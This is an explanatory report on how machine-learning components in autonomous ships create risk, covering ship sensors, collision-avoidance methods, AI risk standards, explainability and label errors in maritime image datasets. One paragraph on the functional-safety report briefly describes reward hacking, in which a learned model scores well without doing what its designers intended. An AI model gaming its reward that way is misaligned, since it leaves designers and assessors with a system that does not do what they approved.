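# Risks that machine-learning components add to autonomous ships

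## Which parts of an autonomous ship use machine learning?

An autonomous ship can, to varying degrees, operate independently of human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for world shipping, calls such a ship a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). These ships range from crewed cargo ships on which software does part of the officers' work to small survey vessels with nobody on board. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), which is voluntary and took effect in July 2026, splits navigation into four jobs: planning the voyage, keeping aware of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. A ship may automate any or all of them.

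Much of the software for these jobs is ordinary code, but some components are learned, meaning that their behaviour comes from fitting to data or from trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022) see two main uses for learned components: detecting and classifying what surrounds the ship, and predicting what will happen next and planning a response. Makers openly advertise learning for detection. Public information about planning is less complete, and at least one large supplier does not disclose what it uses.

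### How learned software differs from ordinary software

In ordinary software, a programmer writes explicit rules, such as sounding an alarm if an echo comes within two miles, and anyone can check them against the specification. But nobody can write down which combinations of several million pixel values amount to a boat, so developers collect examples, and an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a network until its outputs fit them. In *VerifAI*, a study for Germany's maritime agency, Koch, Stach and colleagues distinguish models that hold knowledge in explicit terms, such as a hand-written decision tree, from models that hold it as numbers. In the numerical kind, the training data takes the place of the written specification. If the data contains no kayaks, nobody has specified how the system should handle them, and reading the code will not reveal the omission. Koch and colleagues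 therefore want the training data to have the same statistical make-up as the data the model will receive in use.

Supervised learning is the usual method for recognition. Each training example pairs an input with the correct output, such as a photograph with a box drawn around a vessel and the label "sailing boat". The training algorithm measures the error in a neural network's prediction and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times over the whole collection. Developers then test the network on images they held back from training. The output may be a class, such as "buoy", or a continuous number, such as a vessel's position some minutes ahead. For images, the network is usually a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the picture to detect patterns. An object detector typically gives each prediction a score, and someone must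 choose the threshold above which the ship treats the prediction as a real object. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more boats.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error rather than from a list of correct answers. It acts in an environment, which for ships is normally a simulator, and receives a reward or a penalty after each action. Over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. The designer specifies the desired behaviour through the reward formula and the simulator. The formula might reward progress along the route and penalise close passes. If the simulated boats always hold their course, the agent gets no practice with boats that change course.

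Neither method requires the ship to keep learning at sea. Developers can freeze a model after training, and Koch and colleagues point out that a frozen model gives reproducible results. Murray and colleagues considered learning in service unrealistic for any vessel that needs safety certification, because after some months the system would no longer be the one the authority had approved.

### One encounter, from camera to rudder

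Suppose a cargo ship is steaming north at 12 knots. A small motorboat two nautical miles ahead and one mile to the right is heading west at 6 knots. Several sensors could detect the motorboat. The figures below come from a comparison in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026).

| Sensor | What it delivers | Fineness | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
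| Visible-light camera | Flat colour image | Up to 4K pixels | Medium |
| Thermal camera | Flat heat image | 640 × 512 pixels | Medium |
| X-band radar | Distance and bearing | 1–15 m; 0.5–1° | Long |
| S-band radar | Distance and bearing | 10–30 m; 1–2.3° | Long |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | Cloud of points in three dimensions | About 2 cm in distance | Short to medium |
| AIS | Identity, position, course and speed, as the other vessel reports them | About 10 m | Long |

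The Automatic Identification System (AIS) relies on radio broadcasts, so it can't help detect the motorboat unless the boat carries a working transponder. Radar measures distance well, but at this range one degree of bearing spans about 70 metres, so the echo shows roughly where an object is and very little about what it is. Radar can also miss small, low targets, particularly among echoes from waves or at close range, according to MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026). The ship therefore relies heavily on its cameras to detect and identify a boat like this one.

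Learned components are best established in **detection and classification**. Avikus, a Korean subsidiary of the shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, says that its object detection is based on deep learning (networks with many layers) and that it combines the result with radar and AIS. According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, HD Hyundai fits the Avikus system as standard to its new ships, and it has type approval from DNV, a classification society that sets technical rules for ships and certifies compliance. SEA.AI, a machine-vision company, sells software that sorts what optical and thermal cameras pick up into vessels, buoys, floating debris and people in the water. The class matters for later steps because a sailing boat or a vessel engaged in fishing has different rights of way from a motorboat.

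**Tracking** software must decide whether a shape in one video frame, a shape in the previous frame and a radar echo on a similar bearing all come from the same boat. ESA's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Vessel Navigation* (2022), a presentation of a European Space Agency project, describes a classical method, despite its title. The software discards improbable pairings, matches each detection to its nearest remaining neighbour, and then applies a Bayesian filter, which predicts the target's next position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. People write these equations by hand, but the detections that go into them may come from a learned model. Tracking systems are also starting to use learned methods, and Liu and colleagues survey some that follow vessels in video.

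**Prediction** in its simplest form is school geometry. Let *p* be the boat's position relative to the ship, and *v* the ship's velocity minus the boat's. If both hold course and speed, the time to the closest point of approach and the distance at that moment are

*t* = (*p* · *v*) / |*v*|²  and  *d* = |*p* − *t v*|.

With *p* = (1, 2) nautical miles and *v* = (6, 12) knots, *t* is ten minutes and *d* is zero, so the two will collide. If the tracker had put the boat's speed at 5 knots instead of 6, the same formula would give a miss of about 285 metres. A modest error in the tracker's estimate can therefore change the result even when the formula is correct. Learned predictors replace the assumption of constant speed with a neural network that estimates another vessel's future path. Murray and colleagues list this among the uses of neural networks, and warn that any such forecast carries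 significant uncertainty because people do not always behave as expected.

**Choice of manoeuvre** depends on the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, that determine which vessel gives way and how. When two motor vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must keep clear and, if it can, avoid passing ahead. Here the cargo ship must give way, and it would normally turn right and pass behind the boat.

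Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, show how to do this with no learning at all. Their method, from Texas A&M University and the classification society ABS, runs as follows:

1. For every vessel whose predicted time and distance of closest approach fall below set thresholds, the program works out all the velocities of its own ship that would end in a collision. Plotted as a diagram of speeds and directions, they form a cone.
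2. It draws a straight line along one edge of the cone and rules out everything on the wrong side. The COLREGs determine which edge, so a required turn to starboard leaves only starboard solutions.
3. It adds limits for the ship's top speed and for shallow water.
4. From the velocities that remain it takes the one closest to the planned velocity. In symbols, it minimises |*v* − *v*ref| subject to *Av* ≤ *b*, where *v* is now the ship's own velocity and the rows of *A* and *b* hold the straight-line limits. If nothing remains, the ship slows to a stop.

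To allow for sensor error, Patil and colleagues enlarge the cone by the largest error they expect in the other vessel's position and velocity. An engineer can read and check every step of the method. So far they have demonstrated it only in simulation, and the safety margin works only if the perception system has detected the other vessel, because the method creates no cone for a vessel that was missed.

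Research on learned manoeuvring is active. Patil and colleagues describe growing interest in deep reinforcement learning, but say its need for large amounts of training data and the opacity of the resulting models are obstacles to safety-critical use. The Maritime Executive's *Texas A&M Researchers Develop "Smart" Collision-Avoidance System* (2026) describes "Smart-Sea", which is still in development. It applies machine learning to raw radar images and advises officers on how and when to manoeuvre, but the officers make the decision.

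Ferry Shipping News' *Smart collision avoidance for ferries and passenger vessels* describes a commercial system from the German maker Anschütz that assesses radar and AIS data against the COLREGs and calculates safe options. That description would fit hand-written rules, but it does not exclude learned parts. In August 2026 Anschütz and SEA.AI agreed to combine SEA.AI's machine vision with Anschütz's COLREG-based planning, and design work has only just begun. Avikus' HiNAS Control, which recognises vessels, calculates a route and sets heading and engine speed directly, is harder to classify. The company's brochure, *Hyundai Intelligent Navigation Assistant System* (2025), attributes the avoidance function to "human navigation and captain expertise", which could mean rules that captains helped to write or a model fitted to the tracks that captains sailed. Avikus does not disclose which, and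 an assessor would need quite different evidence in each case.

**Rudder and engine control** is the last step and is mostly conventional. HiNAS Control sends commands to the ship's existing autopilot and engine controls. An autopilot typically compares the ordered heading with the compass heading and moves the rudder by a fixed formula. However, Avikus says that AI chooses the engine speed based on weather, currents and loading. Its product page, *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance*, also says that a certified officer must stay on the bridge, able to take over immediately.

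### Why perception and navigation pose different problems

A detector's output can be checked against the facts. To test whether it detects a motorboat and judges its distance correctly, a crew can put a satellite receiver on the boat and count the detector's mistakes. Murray and colleagues conclude that a perception system needs, in principle, only enough sensor data and good enough algorithms. They also note that the industry has no common scheme of object classes, so people must agree on what to call an object before they can mark a classification wrong.

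Navigation decisions can't be checked against a set of known correct answers. Whether a turn to starboard was right depends partly on what the person in a nearby motorboat does next, and that person may be watching the ship and guessing what it will do. The COLREGs settle only part of this, because they generally address two vessels at a time and rely on "good seamanship" for the rest. When three vessels meet, the outcome depends heavily on the officers' preferences. The wording of the rules is also hard to program. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) gives "safe distance" as an example of a term with no standard number. Some researchers use fuzzy logic to turn such terms into graded values, so that the output reads "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", but someone still has to choose the grades.

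Neither a learned nor a hand-written planner can assume that other ships will obey the COLREGs. The same review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of these rules were the largest contributing factor. A hand-written planner makes its assumptions about other ships visible, whereas a learned one picks them up from its simulator or recorded traffic. Testers of either kind have to judge whole encounters. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that the Dutch research institute MARIN ran the Voyager AI navigation software through 55 benchmark scenarios from DNV, in an assessment that covered effectiveness, COLREG compliance and overall performance.

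Murray and colleagues conclude that machine learning suits perception best, because the task is fairly constrained, and that a rule-based system should probably decide when to call a human. They think it highly unlikely that any automation, with or without machine learning, will handle every encounter under the current COLREGs.

### Calling for help, and knowing when to

When a ship has no officer on the bridge, people may supervise or control it from a remote operations centre. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes a Norwegian design in which one crew ashore watches several ships and sees only the most critical information until a ship needs attention. The screens then switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes over some of the work. The *Marit*, a ship built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still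 had two people on board in July 2026 while awaiting final approval.

Such an arrangement depends on the automation detecting when it has reached its limits, and the MASS Code defines terms for these limits. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions within which one system or function works as designed. For a camera-based detector, it might include a minimum visibility. The operational envelope describes the capabilities and limits of the whole ship, including the ODDs of its systems and the division of tasks between people and software. In thick fog, the detector leaves its ODD, but the ship may remain inside its envelope by using radar and slowing down. IMO calls this a degraded state. If the radar also fails, the ship may leave its envelope. It must then enter a fallback state that the designers defined in advance, which could be stopping and alerting the remote operators.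 If the ship cannot maintain the fallback state, contingency plans apply.

Under the Code, each automated system should also detect whether it is inside its ODD. This is easy in fog, because instruments can measure visibility. It is harder when the ship meets a type of boat that was missing from the training data, because no instrument reading changes and the detector may fail to report the boat even in perfect weather. Murray and colleagues propose that models estimate their own uncertainty and hand over to a person when it is high.

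In June 2026, ABS, Avikus, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the shipowner Polaris Shipping agreed to study a ship's bridge that people would leave unattended only under defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). They are trying to put numbers on those limits, using a 325,000-tonne ore carrier as the test case. Polaris will use records of real crews, including how long people take to respond, to work out where the automation's role should end.

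## Which sources of risk do AI standards list, and how do they apply to ships?

To set limits for an unattended bridge, engineers first need to know what can go wrong with the software that takes over the officers' work. Several researchers have adapted general AI standards to ships. The main list of risks is in ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), written by a joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. An annex names seven risk sources, meaning things that can give rise to risk alone or in combination.

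*Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022), written by the standard's editor, describes the standard as guidance only. The standard contains no requirements, and products cannot be certified against it. It defines "risk" broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad. A shipyard that followed it strictly would consider late delivery and leaked designs as well as collisions. Safety engineers normally use "risk" more narrowly, to mean the likelihood and severity of harm.

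### The seven sources

*A Risk Identification Method for Ensuring AI-Integrated System Safety* (Lee and Lee, 2024) summarises the seven sources for designers of ship systems. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Source | What it covers | Example on a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | More situations can arise than designers can foresee or test | Rowing boats, ferries and a drifting container share a harbour |
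| Lack of transparency and explainability | People lack information about the system, or cannot tell why it gave a particular result | An assessor cannot establish why the detector labelled a yacht as a buoy |
| Level of automation | How much the system does without people, and how control passes back to them | A remote operator receives control two minutes before a collision |
| Machine learning | Poor data or unsuitable training | The training images include almost no wooden fishing boats |
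| System hardware | Faulty sensors or processors, too little computing power or bandwidth | The ship's computer processes video too slowly to follow a fast boat |
| System life cycle | Mistakes in design, testing, updating or reuse | A ferry in Singapore receives a detector trained in Norwegian fjords |
| Technology readiness | Too little experience with a method in a given use | A learned planner has met only simulated traffic |

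The complexity of the environment depends partly on how engineers define the task. Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, give the example of a robot arm that must never grab a person. Recognising every possible person is hard, but engineers can achieve the same goal by allowing the arm to grip only certain workpieces, which they can specify completely. A ship's designers could likewise require it to keep clear of any solid object it cannot identify. The detector would then not need to recognise every type of boat, though the ship would still need to know a boat's type to work out which vessel should give way.

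Hardware faults can affect any computer, but neural networks move far more data and do far more arithmetic than most programs, so a fault has more chances to affect a result. However, Steimers and Schneider mention evidence that some networks have enough redundancy to absorb small memory errors, although nobody can reliably predict how much error a network can absorb. As for readiness, a mature method has a longer record to learn from, but people may stop watching it closely.

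The standard has a separate list of objectives that risk can affect. A summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, gives eleven, including safety, security, fairness and robustness. Two of them overlap with the sources of risk. One is transparency and explainability, whose absence is listed as a source. The other is the quality of training data, because poor data falls under the machine-learning source. An assessor using both lists can easily record the same problem twice.

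### What the functional-safety report adds

A technical report from the same joint committee, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Clause 8 covers automation, transparency, environment, hardware and maturity, much as ISO/IEC 23894 does. It describes particular ways a learned component can go wrong, instead of giving machine learning and the life cycle their own headings. Steimers and Schneider had described most of these problems two years earlier.

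Data drift occurs when the inputs in service move away from the training data, for example because the owner replaces a camera with a different type. In concept drift, the right answer changes even though the inputs can stay the same. If a port doubles its minimum passing distance, a picture that used to mean "safe to proceed" may now mean "too close". Reward hacking occurs when a model trained by trial and error finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The related problem of safe exploration arises because learning by trial and error involves trying bad actions, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous if the agent is steering a real vessel.

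The report also covers inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead a model. Ordinary security checks may not catch the problem, because the software runs as designed and still gives the wrong answer. Sensor noise or a hardware fault might occasionally have a similar effect without an attacker.

These entries are more useful to a ship assessor than the single heading "machine learning", because each suggests a test. The assessor can compare a new camera's pictures with the training images, or look for odd manoeuvres that earn a high reward. According to the report, engineers can check a learned component's program code by existing methods, but a neural network's weights are usually too complex to check that way. Standards for this part of the problem are still being developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a set of application examples,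 was a committee draft in April 2026.

### Carrying the list over to ships

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Considerable Risk Sources and Evaluation Factors for Artificial Intelligence*, made an early attempt to apply the sources to autonomous ships. They started from ISO/IEC 22989, the standard that defines AI terms, and named the six sources in the table above other than machine learning itself. They then proposed 13 factors for evaluating a system against these sources.

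Nine of the factors describe trustworthiness in general. Robustness means keeping up performance in harsh conditions, resilience means recovering quickly after an incident, and controllability means that someone outside the system can step in. The others are reliability, explainability, predictability, transparency, fairness and jurisdictional issues. As an example of unfairness at sea, Lee and Lee's 2024 paper describes a model wrongly trained to treat small vessels as likely pirates. Jurisdiction matters because a ship can sail from one set of rules into another.

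The remaining four factors are numerical scores from machine learning. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 and accuracy can mislead at sea. Suppose one detector has a recall of 95% and a precision of 70%, and another has a recall of 70% and a precision of 95%. Both have an F1 of about 0.81, but among 100 boats the first misses five and the second misses thirty. Accuracy can mislead even more. If only ten of 1,000 patches of a picture contain a boat, a detector that never reports anything is 99% accurate. Recall is therefore the figure to examine first when the concern is an undetected boat, with precision as a check that the crew or the planner will not get too many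 false alarms.

Lee and Lee also compared the list with guidance from two classification societies, DNV and ABS. The guidance covered changes of role at different levels of autonomy, the external environment and hardware failure. It did not explicitly require anyone to verify the AI's performance and reliability, and it did not cover the characteristics peculiar to AI. Murray and colleagues had noticed a similar gap a year earlier. DNV had a separate document on assuring data-driven models, but had not linked it to the approval of autonomous ships.

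Classification societies have since done more. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) is a guidance note solely on machine-learning software. According to the Autonomous Ship Conference's *Recommendations for assessing machine learning systems in autonomous shipping* (2025), the note follows ISO standards and the EU's AI Act. DNV (2026) concluded in March that a single assessment before use is not enough, because AI does not behave as a fixed, predictable component. That reason needs qualifying for ships, because a frozen model does not change. But the traffic and weather around it do, and its maker will eventually want to replace it.

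### Seventeen challenges for a ship's perception system

Murray and colleagues followed the steps developers take to build a perception system and noted 17 challenges. Stars mark the challenges they consider specific to the application. They list the last challenge as both specific and general.

| Step | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Collecting and preparing data | Many examples of a few classes and few of the rest; balancing quality against diversity; wrong labels; no public maritime benchmark data\*; no common scheme of object classes\* |
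| Choosing an algorithm | Methods assume independent examples from one unchanging source; how to fuse results when detecting several objects\* |
| Training, validating and testing | Improvements slow down in highly tuned models; fair comparison needs identical data; repeated experiments fit the model too closely to its training and validation data |
| Evaluating results | Splitting the data properly; standard measures for comparing different models |
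| Analysing gaps | Tracing why performance changed after retraining; standard measures for comparing the performance of one or more models |
| Deploying and replacing | Deciding which version to release; compatibility with older versions; noticing when the model needs retraining\* |

The two entries on standard measures are nearly duplicates, so the exact total of 17 challenges matters less than how they are distributed. Five concern data, two concern the algorithm, and ten arise during training or later. Most of those ten are about finding out how good a model is, or whether a new version is better than the old one.

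A detector's test images should be independent of its training images, but this is hard to achieve with video, because one minute of footage of a ferry yields about 1,500 nearly identical frames. If software assigns the frames at random, nearly identical images end up in both the training and test sets. The detector then scores well because it has fitted that particular ferry, and the score is weak evidence of how well it will detect others. Assigning each voyage entirely to one set would make the test fairer, but it still wouldn't cover ports that nobody filmed.

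On approval, Murray and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of test cases may not reveal how a model will perform in practice, and that its performance will change over its life. They add that developers must achieve the performance, authorities must be able to approve it, and crews must understand its limits. In 2022, the rules did not assign these duties for learned components at each step.

### Why a network's reasons are hard to read

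A neural network that detects objects in video may contain millions of weights. To decide whether part of a picture shows a boat, the computer multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. Usually no single weight stands for "mast" or "bow wave", and many weights affect the result for several kinds of object. People call such a network a black box because an engineer can print out every number and repeat the calculation exactly, yet still be unable to give a reason that a mariner would recognise.

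The standards distinguish transparency from explainability. Transparency means that the right people receive appropriate information about the system, such as its training data, test results and known limits. Explainability means that someone can express the main factors behind a result in terms humans understand. A supplier could share all its information about a system and the results could still be hard to explain. Steimers and Schneider point out that even decision trees can grow too large to follow, so avoiding neural networks does not always solve this problem. Simpler models are easier to inspect, but they often make more mistakes.

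Murray and colleagues describe two methods that show which parts of a picture influenced a network. Guided backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and assigns a weight to each part of the input image. The other, Grad-CAM, produces a coarser heat map that people find easier to read. It works roughly as follows:

1. The network processes the picture and produces a score *y* for the class "boat". On the way, one of its later layers produces a set of grids *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, each of which responds to some visual pattern in different parts of the picture.
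2. The program calculates how much *y* would change if the values in each grid rose slightly, and averages this over the grid. The average, *α*ₖ, measures how much grid *k* matters to the score.
3. It adds the grids together, each multiplied by its *α*ₖ, and sets negative values to zero: *H* = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ). Stretched over the picture and coloured, *H* is the heat map.

A third method, RISE, repeatedly hides random parts of the picture and records how the score changes. It needs no access to the network's internals, so an assessor could use it on a product whose maker keeps the model secret.

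Heat maps can show that a detector relies on the wrong feature. For example, a detector may find motorboats reliably while its heat maps highlight the white wake rather than the hull. The developers then have reason to suspect that it will miss a boat drifting with its engine off, and they can test that. If all the test boats were moving, a high test score alone would not reveal the weakness.

But the same map gives an assessor much less information than it seems to, because it shows only where the influential pixels are and leaves people to guess what about them mattered. If a boat's hull is highlighted, for example, the network may have responded to its shape, its colour or its contrast with the water. Each map also covers only one image, so many sensible maps do not prove that the next will be sensible. Missed boats are a particular problem, because there is no detection to explain unless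 someone already knows that the boat was there. Steimers and Schneider add that an explanation can be clear and coherent but still inaccurate or incomplete.

Murray and colleagues warn that a badly designed explanation may just give operators more information they do not understand. Heat maps are probably most useful to developers looking for faults, and to investigators after an accident if the ship has recorded the video. They can support test results as evidence for approval, but can hardly replace them.

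Estimates of uncertainty indicate how far to trust a particular output. One technique that Murray and colleagues describe is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same picture through the network repeatedly, leaving out random weights each time. Widely scattered answers suggest that the output is uncertain. Uncertainty estimates, too, are weak for boats unlike those in the training data. Steimers and Schneider note that a classifier's margin, meaning how far an example lies from the border between two classes, is a reasonable guide to reliability only where training examples are plentiful. Where there are few or none, the position of the border is largely arbitrary, so a wide margin does not indicate a reliable output.

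### Which sources are specific to learning, and which are causes?

Only the machine-learning source and the forms of drift and reward hacking that the functional-safety report describes are entirely specific to learned components. Opacity also affects hand-written programs, but it is far more severe in large networks than in most of them. The other five sources apply to any complex software. A conventional radar tracker, for example, can perform poorly among wave echoes, malfunction because of faulty memory, and get worse after an update.

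However, learning changes some of these familiar sources, most clearly the life cycle. In ordinary software, engineers can often add a safeguard for one risk without disturbing the others, and test each separately. The functional-safety report points out that training data does not work this way. If developers add thousands of foggy pictures to improve detection in fog, retraining also adjusts weights used on clear nights. Detection on clear nights may then get better or worse, so developers have to test everything again.

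Deussen's slides present all seven sources as causes of risk, but they contribute to errors in different ways. Bad training data, a failed camera or a careless update can each make a detector miss a boat. Opacity usually contributes indirectly, by allowing such faults to go unnoticed in testing and making the cause of an error harder to find afterwards. Low technology readiness also contributes indirectly, because fewer people have had the chance to discover when a new method fails.

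Automation and a complex environment can each cause errors directly or contribute to them indirectly. A complex harbour makes gaps in the data more likely, and its fog or glare can directly degrade the images. A high level of automation leaves fewer people to notice a perception error before the ship acts on it, and the handover itself can produce errors. Opacity can also cause errors directly through the handover. An operator who cannot see why a ship has slowed down may take over and speed up again, towards the hazard that the software had detected.

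### One missed boat, several sources

Lee and Lee (2024) assess a hypothetical electronic chart system with a camera-based collision-avoidance function. In one case, rain, snow or fog prevents the model from detecting an unregistered fishing boat. They classify this as low precision, although missed detections are measured by recall. They rate each problem's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two to get a risk score. Poor model performance in bad weather and a camera that captures nothing in fog each score 16, and the lack of any way for the crew to intervene in fog scores 15. They treat these as separate risks, but all three could contribute to the same collision.

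Two conditions that a detector can handle separately can make it miss a boat when they occur together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector reports anything that scores at least 0.5, and that a familiar type of boat in clear weather scores 0.9. Light mist lowers the score by 0.25. A wooden hull lowers it by the same amount, because the training data contained few wooden hulls. The detector still reports a familiar boat in mist and a wooden boat in clear weather, which both score 0.65, but it misses a wooden boat in mist, which scores 0.4.

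An assessor who tests familiar boats in mist and wooden boats in sunshine will find no misses and may record both risks as under control. If the ship then collides with a wooden boat in mist, an investigator could blame either the mist or the unfamiliar boat, since removing either would have brought the score back above the threshold. Counting the accident under both "environment" and "machine learning" would make it look like two problems, and fixing either one would appear to solve only half.

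The other sources of risk can contribute to the same encounter. For example, an update last month may have raised the threshold from 0.35 to 0.5 to reduce false alarms from buoys. Before the update, the detector would have reported the wooden boat. The testers could not see how small the margin had become because the detector is opaque, and nobody was on the bridge to see the boat. To find this fault before an accident, the assessor has to test wooden boats in mist, using the software version that the ship will carry.

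## How do faults in the training data cause errors at sea?

Training data serves as a learned detector's specification, so a faulty example acts like a faulty line in that specification. ISO/IEC's functional-safety report, TR 5469, warns that a model will probably learn whatever its data contains, though not always perfectly. This includes mistakes, so if people have repeatedly labelled small ferries as speedboats, a well-trained detector will do the same.

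### The Singapore Maritime Dataset and its correction

In 2016 researchers had almost no public footage for comparing methods of detecting ships in video. Prasad, Rajan and colleagues therefore filmed the waters around Singapore. Their paper, *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (2016), presented 32 videos from the shore and four from a moving vessel, with 192,980 labelled objects. These videos became the Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD). *Maritime vision datasets for autonomous navigation* (Jungbauer, Huang and Mayer, 2025) compared 25 public collections and found that SMD and its later correction were the most cited of their periods.

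Volunteers without expert knowledge labelled SMD. In *Object Detection and Classification Based on YOLO-V5 with Improved Maritime Dataset*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) found boxes that were too loose or too tight, objects with no box and objects in the wrong class. To make SMD-Plus, they corrected these faults and merged "boat" with "speed boat", because apparently identical craft carried both labels.

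| Class | Labels in SMD | Labels in SMD-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel or ship | 117,436 | 125,872 |
| Boat and speed boat | 9,460 | 14,021 |
| Ferry | 8,588 | 3,431 |
| Kayak | 4,308 | 3,798 |
| Buoy | 3,065 | 3,657 |
| Sailing boat | 1,926 | 1,926 |
| Other | 12,564 | 24,993 |
| Flying bird or plane | 650 | Class removed |
| Swimming person | 0 | Class removed |

The "ferry" class lost 60% of its labels, but the collection as a whole gained about 19,700, or 12%, probably because the volunteers had left many objects unmarked.

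To score a detector, researchers compare each predicted box with the labelled one and divide the area they share by the area they cover together. An overlap of at least 0.5 usually counts as a correct detection. Average precision is the detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall, and 1 is a perfect score. A stricter version averages the results for ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

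Kim and colleagues trained four YOLO detectors, which locate and classify objects in a single pass, to tell objects from background without identifying the type of object. The usual score rose from 0.70–0.77 on SMD to 0.85–0.90 on SMD-Plus, and the strict score rose from 0.30–0.41 to 0.43–0.53. Some of the gain comes from fairer scoring rather than better detection, because Kim and colleagues had corrected the test labels as well as the training labels. Only better detection would help a ship at sea, and measuring it separately would require scoring detectors trained on the old labels against the corrected test set.

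### How bad labels lead to bad detections

Loosely drawn boxes matter most for small, distant boats. Suppose a motorboat fills 20 by 10 pixels and a volunteer draws a box around it that is three pixels too large on every side. The box covers 26 × 16 = 416 pixels, while the boat covers 200. A detector that outlines the boat perfectly gets an overlap of 200/416, or 0.48, which is too low to count as a match, so the test records both a missed boat and a false alarm. For a ship of 200 by 100 pixels, the same labelling error gives an overlap of 0.92.

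A detector trained on loose boxes also learns to draw loose boxes, which can distort estimates of distance. A system with only a camera can judge distance by how far below the horizon a boat's waterline appears. For example, if the camera is 20 metres above a flat sea and its picture is 3,840 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees, the waterline of a boat two nautical miles away appears about 20 pixels below the horizon. If the bottom of the boat's box is three pixels too low, the system places the boat almost 500 metres too close. At one nautical mile, the same three pixels cause an error of only about 130 metres. The boat therefore seems to approach about a fifth more slowly than it does, and the ship may turn too late.

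Missing labels can make a detector ignore boats altogether. In training, the network normally treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background, so it receives a penalty for reporting an unlabelled boat. Suppose annotators marked only 40% of the faint boats near the horizon, and that nothing visible distinguishes these from the ones they skipped. A common formula for the penalty on a score *p* then averages

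−0.4 log *p* − 0.6 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.4. If the ship reports only objects that score at least 0.5, an ideally trained detector will miss every one of these boats, even though the annotators found two in five.

Testing may not reveal that a detector misses faint boats. If the same annotators skipped these boats in both the training and test images, the test does not count the misses as errors, and it counts a better detector's correct detections as false alarms. The worse detector can then score higher.

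*Re-annotation of training samples for robust maritime object detection* (2022) describes a method that looks for poor labels during training and replaces them with the detector's own current predictions. On three data sets, the method improved performance over a baseline by 5.5%, 8.0% and 13.7% when a quarter of the data had poor labels, and by 18.7%, 58.5% and 94.2% when half did. Because the method relies on the detector's predictions, it is unlikely to restore labels for a kind of boat that the detector has never learned to recognise.

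In *Boat Detection and Classification in Port Areas Using Deep Learning*, Mohammadghavami (2026) corrected by hand the boxes marking boats in a collection of 19,337 images from the port of Split in Croatia. The corrections raised four detectors' scores on a strict accuracy measure by 0.026 to 0.036 when images were reduced to 640 pixels across, and by 0.073 to 0.086 at 1,280 pixels. A shipowner who pays for sharper cameras may therefore gain less than expected if the training labels are imprecise.

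### When people disagree about what to call a boat

Detectors find objects more reliably than they classify them. On SMD-Plus, the largest of the four detectors scored 0.88 when it only had to separate objects from background, and 0.57 when it also had to choose among seven classes. Part of the drop arises because the average gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Vague classes also make the task harder. For example, the "Other" class in the original SMD included both clearly recognisable people and unidentifiable blurred shapes.

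Researchers often avoid the problem by using fewer classes. In *A Benchmark for Deep Learning Based Object Detection in Maritime Environments*, Moosbauer, König and colleagues (2019) reduced SMD's ten classes to "object" and "background" because several had too few examples for training. The Finnish collection ABOships had nine classes, and its relabelled successor has four. *A Benchmark for Maritime Object Detection with Centernet* (Iancu and colleagues, 2023) reports a best average precision of 74.4% on the new version. Scores before and after such a merger are not comparable, because a detector with fewer classes can make fewer kinds of error.

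Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) went furthest in *WUTDet*, labelling all 381,378 objects in their 100,576 images as "ship". They argue that a ship's type is not critical for avoiding collisions, and that annotators could not reliably identify the type of a distant ship. The second reason is sound, but the first is only partly right, because a vessel's type can determine which vessel must give way. If the detector doesn't distinguish types, another component has to supply that information.

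Combining image collections to get more data causes a further problem when the collections label different kinds of object. If one collection labels buoys and another labels only ships, training rewards the network for reporting a buoy in some pictures and penalizes it for doing so in others. When Liang and colleagues merged test images from three collections, they made the labels consistent by deleting all but the ship labels, so the resulting test cannot show whether a detector finds buoys.

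### Test images that resemble the training images

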